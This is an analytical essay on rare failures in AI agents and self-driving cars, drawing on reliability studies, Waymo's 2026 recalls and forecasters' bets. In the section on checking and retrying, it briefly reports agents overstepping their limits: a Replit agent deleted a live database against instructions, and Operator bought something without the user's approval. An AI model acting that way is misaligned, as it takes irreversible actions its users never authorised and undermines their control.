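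If all three claims are true, success rates rise quickly while developers fix the common problems, then stay just short of what the job requires, perhaps for years. A forecaster who extends the early rise will set the date too early and repeatedly defer it. The long tail is not a hard barrier, because no single problem blocks progress, and listing the known obstacles cannot rule it out.

Developers would soon find and fix failures if they came from a few causes, and could collect examples on purpose if the causes were rare but easy to foresee. The argument therefore depends on how many kinds of problem there are and how quickly new kinds stop appearing. Statisticians have a way to estimate the latter.

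### How long new kinds of case keep turning up

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Suppose that a tester has sorted N cases into kinds, and that N₁ of those kinds have come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of a kind nobody has seen is

N₁ / N.

The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases that are the only one of their kind. If a tester removes one past case at random, it will differ in kind from all the rest only if it was one of these single cases. For example, if 94 of 1,000 customer requests are the only one of their kind, the next request has about a 9.4% chance of being new.

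How fast this chance falls depends on how the kinds are distributed. If a job consists of 100 equally common kinds of case, a system that has met 1,000 cases has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of meeting a new kind next. In a long tail, the frequencies may instead follow a power law, in which the r-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/r^a. The chance of a new kind then falls roughly as

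N^(−(1 − 1/a)).

The table gives this chance for three values of a. A smaller a means a heavier tail.

| Cases seen so far | a = 2 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 9.4% | 35% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 0.09% | 3.5% |

Cutting the chance tenfold takes 100 times as many cases if *a* is 2, 1,000 times as many if it is 1.5, and a million times as many if it is 1.2. Nobody has measured *a* for office work or research. This is a large gap in the long-tail argument because the three values lead to very different forecasts.

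The number of cases also depends on the type of work. Developers have reached rows well down the table for short chatbot questions, but they have not reached the first row for year-long projects.

A new kind of case does not always cause a failure. People handle unfamiliar situations by reasoning from familiar ones, and language models do this too, as their high scores on the original ARC-AGI puzzles suggest. If a system handles nine out of ten new kinds correctly, its failure rate from this source is a tenth of the figure in the table. This adds one nine of reliability, but the failure rate still falls as slowly as before unless the system also gets better at handling unfamiliar cases. Much of the disagreement about the long tail is about whether systems are getting better at this.

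### Small failure rates in long tasks

Rare failures matter more in long tasks. If a system must succeed at all n steps of a task, and succeeds at each independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
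| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, its 50% time horizon is a half-life. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of under a minute and a half.

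Real agents do not fit the model exactly. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas the model predicts three times shorter. METR had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence, so the horizons that matter most to the long-tail argument are extrapolations.

Ord later changed his mind and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, which would make the table above too pessimistic about long tasks. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that this conclusion doesn't follow from a horizon curve alone. Suppose that some tasks contain a trap that the agent almost always falls into and others contain none. The agent fails the trapped tasks early, so the tasks that last longer are mostly those without a trap. The overall failure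 rate then appears to fall over time even if it stays constant within every task.

Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when an AI tried one of METR's tasks several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the horizon at which an agent succeeds four times in a row is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. In Zhao's model, a constant failure rate within each task would make it four times shorter. Failures therefore depend partly on the task and are not purely random. An agent with an 80% success rate may do most of its tasks reliably and fail the rest nearly every time, much as the long-tail reply predicts.

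### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, offers a well-known rule for how long it takes to eliminate rare failures. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he described progress as a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in five years, with more still to go. He expects the same pattern wherever failure has serious consequences, including in software that handles personal data.

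Karpathy's rule of equal work per nine is fairly optimistic. If developers fix one kind of problem at a time, starting with the most common, and a is 2, they must fix about 6 kinds to bring failures down to 10%, about 60 to reach 1%, and about 600 to reach 0.1%. Each nine then takes about ten times as much work as the one before. The rule can hold only if something offsets this growth, such as better tools or training methods that fix many kinds of problem at once.

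His rule also leads to a long wait only if the work done each year stays about the same. Suppose that a nine takes c years at the present level of effort and that effort grows by a factor G each year. The time needed for n more nines is

t = ln(1 + n × c × ln G) / ln G.

Karpathy's figures imply that c is about two years. The table shows how long it would take to gain four more nines, from 90% to 99.999%, under his rule and under two harsher ones.

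| Work needed per nine | Constant effort | Effort grows 50% a year | Effort doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same each time | 8 years | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Twice as much each time | 30 years | 6.4 years | 4.4 years |
| Ten times as much each time | About 2,200 years | 17 years | 11 years |

The wait is much shorter if effort grows each year, and this is where AI differs most from a car company with a steady budget. The computing power used in the largest training runs has more than doubled each year, so total effort could plausibly double annually for a while, although only part of it goes into reliability. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the last and effort doubles every year, nines eventually arrive about 3.3 years apart. If growth in effort stalls for lack of electricity or investors, the wait moves back towards the left-hand column. Karpathy told Patel that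 his own estimate of about a decade was an intuition from some 15 years of watching AI predictions, not the result of a calculation like this.

### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the fullest study of how dependable AI agents are. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

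Each model attempted each task five times. For every task, the researchers took the share of successes, p, and computed its outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. With four successes, the success rate p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6² = 0.36. With three, the score is 0.04. The formula gives high scores to agents whose results are predictable, whether good or bad.

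Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs, comparing results, actions taken and cost | Low in every model; smaller models often did as well or better |
| Robustness | Injected faults into 20% of calls, changed data formats, reworded the instructions | Most models coped with faults; several lost accuracy when the wording changed |
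| Predictability | Asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work | Calibration improved noticeably; on GAIA, agents got no better at telling which answers were wrong |
| Safety | Had another AI check for broken rules and rate the harm | Far fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results on average, so that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A well-calibrated agent can still be useless as a warning system if it states the same 80% confidence for its right and wrong answers.

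The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months it rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the tighter structure of τ-bench makes steady behaviour easier. They left safety out of the score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. Its two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and each model ran with only one scaffold, the software that connects it to its tools. An AI judged the safety results, and the choice of measures was partly subjective. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where possible, so the models may be less consistent in ordinary use than in the study. The newest models in the study predate GPT-6 Astra.

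The study also provides little evidence about the long tail. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, five successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that an agent fails less than 45% of the time on that task. Five runs per task can show whether an agent is 90% reliable, but not whether it is 99.9% reliable.

The per-model results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* make the lack of progress look less stark. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, has 20.5% accuracy on τ-bench and an overall reliability of 0.70. Its reliability score is high partly because it fails so consistently, with an outcome consistency of 0.76. The page for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, shows 79.5% accuracy and a reliability of 0.89 on the benchmark where it did better. If that benchmark is τ-bench, the failure rate fell by 74% in two years and the shortfall from a perfect reliability score of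 1 fell by 63%, a fairly small difference. But almost all of the reliability gain came from predictability, which rose from 0.38 to 0.84, while consistency rose only from 0.74 to 0.84.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan described three ways they could be wrong. Their measures might be badly chosen. High enough accuracy might make reliability irrelevant, though they think high-stakes unsupervised work needs three to five nines and doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that. And reliability might be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy, since a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject the straight line because, like Karpathy, they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

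### Later measurements in 2026

Other tests in 2026 also found large differences between attempts at the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5 on tasks on a computer screen, with ten attempts at each task. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%, so its results varied on about 42%.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) made the services that agents rely on fail up to 60% of the time. The share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share it completed all three times dropped sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, completing 56.5% of tasks all three times at the highest fault rate. The Princeton group had found that models coped well with faults, but it injected them at a lower rate and measured average accuracy, which hides this loss of consistency.

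In October, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reported results from repeated runs of 50 tasks under identical conditions. Outcomes varied on 18% of the tasks for a model the paper calls GPT-Sol and on 46% for Claude Sonnet. Runs that did worse than the recorded one roughly cancelled out runs that did better, so the average score barely moved, and a benchmark that reports only the average would not show this variation.

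These tests used different tasks and models, so they can't establish a trend. But they show that agents released in the past year are still less than 90% consistent on many ordinary tasks.

### Checking the work and trying again

Many jobs do not need an agent to be right the first time. A programmer can run tests on code, and an accountant can check that the books balance. Suppose that an agent fails a fraction f of its attempts, that a check catches a fraction d of the failures, and that the agent starts afresh whenever the check rejects its work. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

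f(1 − d) / (1 − fd).

If an attempt fails 10% of the time and a check catches 90% of failures, retrying the caught failures cuts the failure rate to 1.1%, so a fairly good check adds about one nine of reliability. Checks along the way help long tasks most. With the same check after every step, a 100-step task with a 99% success rate per step goes from a 37% chance of success to about 90%.

Checking and retrying helps much less when the same tasks fail every time. Suppose the agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks and gets three attempts at each. The check then wrongly passes 2.7% of all the work and leaves another 7.3% for someone else to do. Real agents have both occasional and consistent failures. In the computer-use test, some tasks failed only on some attempts, and others failed on every attempt.

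An agent cannot always check its own work either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which asking models to reconsider their answers led them to replace correct ones with wrong ones. It also describes models whose early mistakes made later ones more likely, though a Qwen3 model set to reason before answering stayed fairly steady for 100 turns. Outside checks are more dependable, and they exist for code and for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, but mostly not for legal strategies or research plans.

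Some mistakes also can't be fixed by trying again. Rabanser and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's approval. Air Canada had to pay damages after its chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's rules did not allow. To avoid such mistakes, an agent has to recognise a risky step before taking it, but agents have improved least at telling which of their attempts are likely to fail.

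### People fail too

AGI only has to match skilled people, who make mistakes. People answer a little over 90% of GAIA's questions correctly, which is about one nine of reliability. An agent could match that score and still fall far short of aviation's standards.

People's success rates may also fall more slowly than models' as tasks get longer. Zhao cites Hamilton (2026), who fitted success rates with the curve exp(−(t/s)^κ), where t is task length and s sets the scale. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a lower κ means that success falls more slowly with length. Hamilton put κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. If a person and a model both succeed on 90% of one-hour tasks, those values imply that the person would succeed on 78% of ten-hour tasks and the model on 43 to 66%. People may notice and fix their own mistakes more often, although Zhao's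 warning about reading too much into such curves applies here too.

Some jobs need more than 90% reliability. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers travel about 90 million miles for each death, and any replacement has to compete with that. Human reliability varies between jobs and tends to be highest where mistakes have killed people and the work has come to include training, procedures and second opinions. An AI that joined such a system would benefit from those safeguards, so a fair comparison is between a hospital with the AI and one without it. The AI and its human colleagues can catch each other's mistakes if they make different ones, but if everyone relies on copies of one model, a single blind spot affects them all.

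### Whether reliability follows capability

The most optimistic view of the long tail is that nobody needs to fix rare failures one by one, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes of every kind. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers some support for this. It ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers that the best agents have almost mastered. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, both in its results and in how much text it generated. But the agents passed 93% of the runs while reporting an average confidence of only 32%, so a user who relied on their stated confidence would have rechecked much correct work.

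Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. Of two equally accurate agents, one may always fail on the same tasks, which a user can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time. They also found that larger models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing the same task.

Trends in time horizons provide a more direct test. METR's 2025 paper found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days, a difference within the margin of error. If horizons at higher success rates keep pace too, high reliability will come after a delay. Ord's model puts the 99% horizon 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability adds 3.3 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the delay is about two years for 99% and another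 13 months for each extra nine. If the 50% horizon reached one work month in May 2027, the 99% horizon would reach it around May 2029 and the 99.9% horizon in mid-2030. If horizons doubled only every seven months, the 50% horizon would reach one work month in March 2028, and the 99% horizon would follow about 43 months later, in late 2031.

OpenAI's data from real work are less encouraging. In the rough fit to those data, the 80% horizon barely rose during 2026 while the 50% horizon more than doubled. If this continues, the delay between the two horizons will keep growing. The fit is fragile, but it is probably the best evidence so far that a long tail is slowing AI agents.

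Training directly for reliability may also help. Calibration and safety improved noticeably in the Princeton study, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for them, but companies publish too little about their methods to confirm this. Consistency improved little. It may be harder to train, or developers may not have tried hard, since public benchmarks mostly reward a high average. Rabanser and colleagues do not claim to know whether general methods will improve reliability everywhere or each part of it will need its own slow work.

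### AGI's existence or its unsupervised use

A long tail of rare failures could delay AGI itself, or it could delay only when people let AGI work alone. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a person from systems that act without review. Programming assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person.

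However, reviewing an AI's work takes time. If checking the work takes a quarter as long as doing it, a person can at most quadruple their output, however good the AI is. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why test scores have risen so fast while employment has changed so little. People would have less to review if an agent could tell which cases it can't handle. If those were 5% of cases and the agent passed only them to a person, that person could cover 20 times as many.

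Rare failures delay AGI's existence if the AI fails cases that skilled people handle routinely. Such an AI does not yet do the full range of cognitive work as well as they do, however high its average performance. An AI that fails only rare cases that skilled people also fail can still meet the narrow definition. Dealing with exceptions is a large part of what firms pay experienced staff to do, so an AI that needs a person for every exception lacks an ability that AGI requires. Failures that appear only in long projects are the strongest evidence that an AI is not yet AGI, since skilled people complete such projects.

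The long tail of rare failures probably matters least in AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power, and another agent can repeat it. A developer could therefore use unreliable agents to improve the next model, and so speed up AI research, long before a hospital or bank would trust them. But research agents can also fail in rare and damaging ways, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

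## Self-driving cars, a software goal that was deferred

Self-driving cars have most of the advantages that people claim for AGI over hardware goals, but they arrived much later than their developers had promised. A self-driving car is an ordinary car with extra sensors and a computer, so most of the difficulty is in the software. Developers can change that software overnight, test it over millions of simulated miles and copy it to every car they own. They also had billions of dollars to spend, and their test results improved for years. However, a car that makes a mistake at speed may kill someone, while an AI research agent can usually repeat a failed experiment.

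### Demonstrations and missed dates

Cars have driven themselves in demonstrations since the 1980s. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that his van had driven itself along an autobahn near Munich at about 90 kilometres an hour. In 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert without a driver. The best entry covered about seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a third contest on mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

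In 2013 one of Google's cars drove Karpathy around Palo Alto for half an hour without a mistake, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. In a talk twelve years later, he told this story and said the problem was still not solved, according to Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*.

Test results, like the demonstrations, suggested progress. Waymo reported to the state of California that its test drivers had to take over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015, every 5,000 in 2016 and every 30,000 in 2020. The distance between takeovers doubled about every 13 months. But nobody knew how long that distance had to be before a car could drive without a test driver, so nobody could use the trend to predict when that would happen.

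Most public forecasts put the arrival of self-driving cars at about 2020. Brooks recalled in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, once hoped his son would not need a driving licence because driverless cars would be plentiful by then. Ford promised a fully autonomous ride service for 2021. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 82,000 vehicles from Chrysler and Jaguar. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million self-driving cars on the road the next year. Brooks publicly predicted that there would be no driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020, and he was right. When Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat with a switch to stop the car.

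Waymo opened the first driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2024.

### Waymo's service in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is far ahead of its American rivals. The best official indication of its size comes from the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which counted 3,871 vehicles in a June recall of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system (NHTSA, 2026). The count excludes Waymo's newer vehicles.

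| Measure | Latest figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Service area | Parts of 15 US metropolitan areas | Company |
| Fleet | At least 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 | Regulator |
| Paid rides | Over 500,000 a week, up from 50,000 in May 2024 | Company |
| Distance without a driver | 270 million miles to June 2026 | Company |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer than human drivers | Company |
| Freeway trips | None since November 2026 | Regulator and company |

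The number of rides has grown quickly, though more slowly recently. Waymo went from 50,000 rides a week to 250,000 in the eleven months to April 2025, and to 500,000 over the next eleven months, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Waymo (2025) expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026, but in late October 2026 its public figure was still "more than 500,000".

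The service is also concentrated in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that San Francisco had more than 1,200 of the cars in September and Los Angeles more than 900. Houston had just over 50, and they covered 130 square kilometres, under a tenth of the city.

Waymo's safety record is impressive, with some reservations. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, Waymo had about 185 such crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 1,026. The company also claims a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries. Waymo produced these figures, which cover five cities, and also calculated the human crash rate used for comparison. A peer-reviewed analysis of an earlier 56.7 million miles also found large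 reductions, but Waymo's researchers wrote it. Even 270 million miles are too few to settle much about deaths, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave.

Independent evidence supports this. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) cites federal data showing that Waymo's crashes in the county tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. But about 80% of this year's crashes there caused no apparent injury, fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury, and the crash rate per million miles has fallen every year since 2023.

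### Failures that came back after a fix

Waymo lost its freeway service in November 2026 despite a good average safety record. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended freeway trips in other states as well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV was objecting to a kind of failure that kept recurring.

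Waymo's cars had entered construction zones in the spring too. The company paused freeway trips in May, issued the June recall (in this industry, usually a software update), and later resumed the trips. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons for the earlier incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is an example of the entanglement that McNerney and colleagues modelled, because a rule that makes the car safer in one situation makes it less safe in another.

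Waymo's problems with school buses followed the same pattern. American drivers must wait behind a stopped school bus while its red lights flash, and some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct this with a software update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citation since March.

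CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other failures, including cars that drove into flooded streets and cars that shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Another car was following a police officer's hand signals when something blocked its view of the officer, and it then collided. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. It had not yet found a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

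These failures involve situations that every learner driver knows about, such as school buses and roadworks, though together they look like the long tail of rare problems that sceptics describe. The hard part has been handling every variation of a known situation without causing problems elsewhere. Waymo's crash rate still kept falling throughout, so the failures have limited where the cars may go but haven't stopped them from improving.

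### Christiano's lost bets

Early in 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving rides in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, at 50 to 60% in mid-2017 and at under 50% by 2018. By the deadline only Phoenix clearly qualified, and he lost.

The ten-city condition was met in 2026, though the month depends on what counts as available. In February Waymo began carrying passengers in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing its total to ten markets two years and seven months after the deadline. Riders in Dallas and Houston had to join an interest list until August, when Waymo opened both cities to everyone. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa followed on 14 October, by which time at least ten cities were open to anyone with the right app. By this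 stricter count, the delay was three years and three months. The goal took ten to eleven years instead of the seven and a half that Christiano had allowed.

His next forecast was much better. In 2023 his median estimate was that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities in two and a half years, or by January 2026. Orlando is too small for that list, so Nashville became the tenth city in April, or October on the stricter count. His forecast was off by three to nine months. Forecasting the spread of a service that already existed in one city was probably easier than forecasting the first one.

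Some of his bets had the harder condition that the service cover more than half of the commutes in each city, which he expected to take until early 2027. With about 50 cars in Houston, the service is still far from that.

Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30 to 40%. He had spent only ten to twenty hours on the subject and had relied on the general principle that seven years is a long time and people are too confident that today's limits will last. He still thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology was close enough for the outcome to depend on chance events such as the pandemic.

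He concluded from the experience that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much wider than one would infer from academic benchmark scores, and that sceptical forecasts deserve somewhat more weight than he had given them. He called the second lesson a small update, because someone who gives an event even odds should not be very surprised when it doesn't happen.

He rejected three other lessons that people often draw:

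- **Experts were wildly optimistic.** Most of the people he consulted thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy.
- **Driving is an easy problem that AI should solve long before software engineering.** He thought that it could easily be as hard as an engineer's or scientist's work, or harder.
- **Poor reliability will hold up AI everywhere.** Driving is unusual because most of it is easy and the main thing is not to fail in rare dangerous moments. Engineers can test their work before anyone relies on it.

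He also gave transformative AI, by which he meant systems as economically important as cheap simulations of any human expert, about a 30% chance of arriving by July 2033. In hindsight, he would have given self-driving cars a similar chance. But the people who worked on driving had thought 30% was too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought it was too low.

### Brooks's lower bound

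Brooks used the delay in self-driving cars to argue that forecasts of AGI were far too early. Human-level AGI could drive as well as a person, so it cannot arrive before a car that drives itself anywhere. The industry calls such a car Level 5, whereas a Level 4 car needs no driver but works only in certain areas or conditions. By 2019 Urmson was saying that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to join the traffic on ordinary roads. If so, AGI would not arrive before 2049 to 2069, and Brooks considered even that a very low bound. In an earlier survey he had predicted 2200, and he later wished he had said 2300.

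The argument is valid if AGI includes driving, as it does under the wide reading. The narrow reading covers only work done through a computer, so it does not require AGI to drive. People can drive a car remotely through a screen, but signal delay makes this hard for them too, and few would call it ordinary computer work.

The estimate of 30 to 50 years is weaker than the logic. In interviews that one of Brooks's readers collected, Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50. Brooks replied that those early services would work only in limited areas and would not be Level 5, and he was right, since no car has reached Level 5. But Urmson seems to have been estimating when driverless cars would be widespread, and a car that could drive anywhere might exist long before that. An AGI could likewise exist long before most firms used one, so his estimate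 is a poor guide to when AGI will first exist.

The lower bound also sets no minimum interval between the two events, so AGI could arrive a month after Level 5 driving, or be the system that achieves it. AGI could be close even while cars still drive into roadworks, because AI can change a great deal in a decade. In 2011 most AI researchers regarded neural networks as a sideline, and AlexNet, the program that changed their minds, came out the next year.

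Since 2019 Waymo has met all three of Brooks's conditions for a true driverless taxi. Its cars carry no safety driver, members of the public choose the destination and pay, and the cars share regular streets with human drivers. But Brooks also expected such a taxi to go anywhere an ordinary one goes, which Waymo's cars do not yet do. They currently can't take the freeway.

### Five causes of the delay

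Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that self-driving was "not even near done". He counts it as finished when people no longer need a driving licence. He argued that Waymo ran very few cars because each one cost more than it earned, and that remote staff helped the cars more than passengers might expect. He said he was guessing at some details of Waymo's operation. A few months earlier, he had predicted that self-driving would definitely succeed.

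Waymo's fleet has grown from over 1,000 cars in mid-2025 to nearly 3,900. Karpathy's point about scale still holds, because Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. Waymo's cars took years to drive 270 million miles, which Americans cover in about 45 minutes.

Several causes slowed driving, and they apply to digital work to very different degrees.

| Cause of delay | Effect on driving | Does it apply to digital work? |
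|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Main cause of the wait before 2020, and still limits where cars go | Yes, where a mistake does harm before anyone can check it |
| Liability and permits | Slowed the spread from state to state | Partly, mainly in licensed professions |
| Limited computing on board | Kept driving models small and fast | Hardly at all |
| Cost per vehicle | Each extra rider needs more cars | Much less |
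| City-by-city rollout | Months of work in each new city | Partly, since each firm has its own systems |

**Rare events.** Christiano and Karpathy disagree about whether rare events matter as much in other work as they do in driving. Karpathy thinks they do in serious software. Patel mentioned an estimate that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and noted that an AI would do that much work much sooner. At 30 miles an hour, 400,000 miles take about 13,300 hours, which 10,000 copies of an AI working at once would finish in 80 minutes. Counting mistakes over time makes AI look worse than it is, because the copies would also do 10,000 people's work, so the fair comparison is mistakes per task.

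The main difference is that people can check most software's output before using it, while a car cannot undo a manoeuvre that goes wrong. Christiano is therefore probably right about most software, and Karpathy about systems that act directly on bank accounts or live databases.

**Liability and permits.** Waymo owns its cars, so it is responsible for their crashes. Its rival Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, took from 28 January to 14 August 2026 to approve one of Waymo's applications (CPUC, 2026). New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey still require a person behind the wheel, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*.

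Permits explain much less of the delay before 2020, because the technology wasn't ready yet. Arizona had welcomed driverless cars since 2015, but Waymo didn't offer the public rides without safety drivers in Phoenix until 2020.

**A car's on-board computing is limited.** A car needs to react within a fraction of a second. At 100 kilometres an hour it travels 28 metres each second, so it cannot wait for a distant data centre or compute for several minutes. Its computer also has to run off its battery. A 2019 Tesla driving chip draws about 36 watts, so ten hours of driving uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or 0.7% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. On the same kind of chip, ten times as much computing would use about 7% of the battery, and a hundred times as much would use 65%. Language models improved greatly through increases of that size, which car makers could not match. An AI that writes reports has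 no such limit, though Karpathy expects that serving millions of office workers will also require fairly quick answers.

**Cost per vehicle.** Vital City's figures of about 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 paid rides a week work out to 19 rides per car per day. At that rate, each extra million rides a week would take about 7,500 more cars, plus depots and chargers. Waymo (2026) announced raising $16 billion, partly to expand its fleet. An AI developer needs more chips to serve more customers, but it doesn't have to add vehicles. Karpathy agreed with Patel on this, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything in the physical world.

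Before launching in a city, Waymo maps it, runs trials on closed courses and tests in stages on public roads. Waymo took from 2020 to 2024 to launch in its first three cities and about two years to launch in the next twelve. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to paid rides within months. Patel suggested that moving AI into a new kind of office work would be like opening in another city, because language models already have the common sense that driving software had to acquire from scratch. Karpathy was not sure how much of that common sense the models already have, since they still make many mistakes.

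Cost and on-board computing, the causes that apply least to digital work, may have slowed the growth of driverless fleets considerably. But they do not explain why cars that drove perfectly for half an hour in 2013 could not carry passengers without a human driver for another seven years. The main reason was rare events, the cause that digital work is most likely to share.

### Moravec's paradox

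Driving may be harder for a machine than much office work. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that engineers could fairly easily build a computer that played board games like an adult, but had great trouble giving one the eyesight and movement of a small child, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' senses and movement, and very little time to improve abstract reasoning. People find seeing effortless and algebra hard, so they misjudge which will be hard for a machine. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving.

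Events in 2026 fit the paradox well. AI has solved open problems in mathematics that professionals had failed to solve, while Waymo's cars still have trouble with traffic cones. On this view, other human skills never had to be harder for AI than driving, so slow progress on driving is little evidence about progress in research or accounting.

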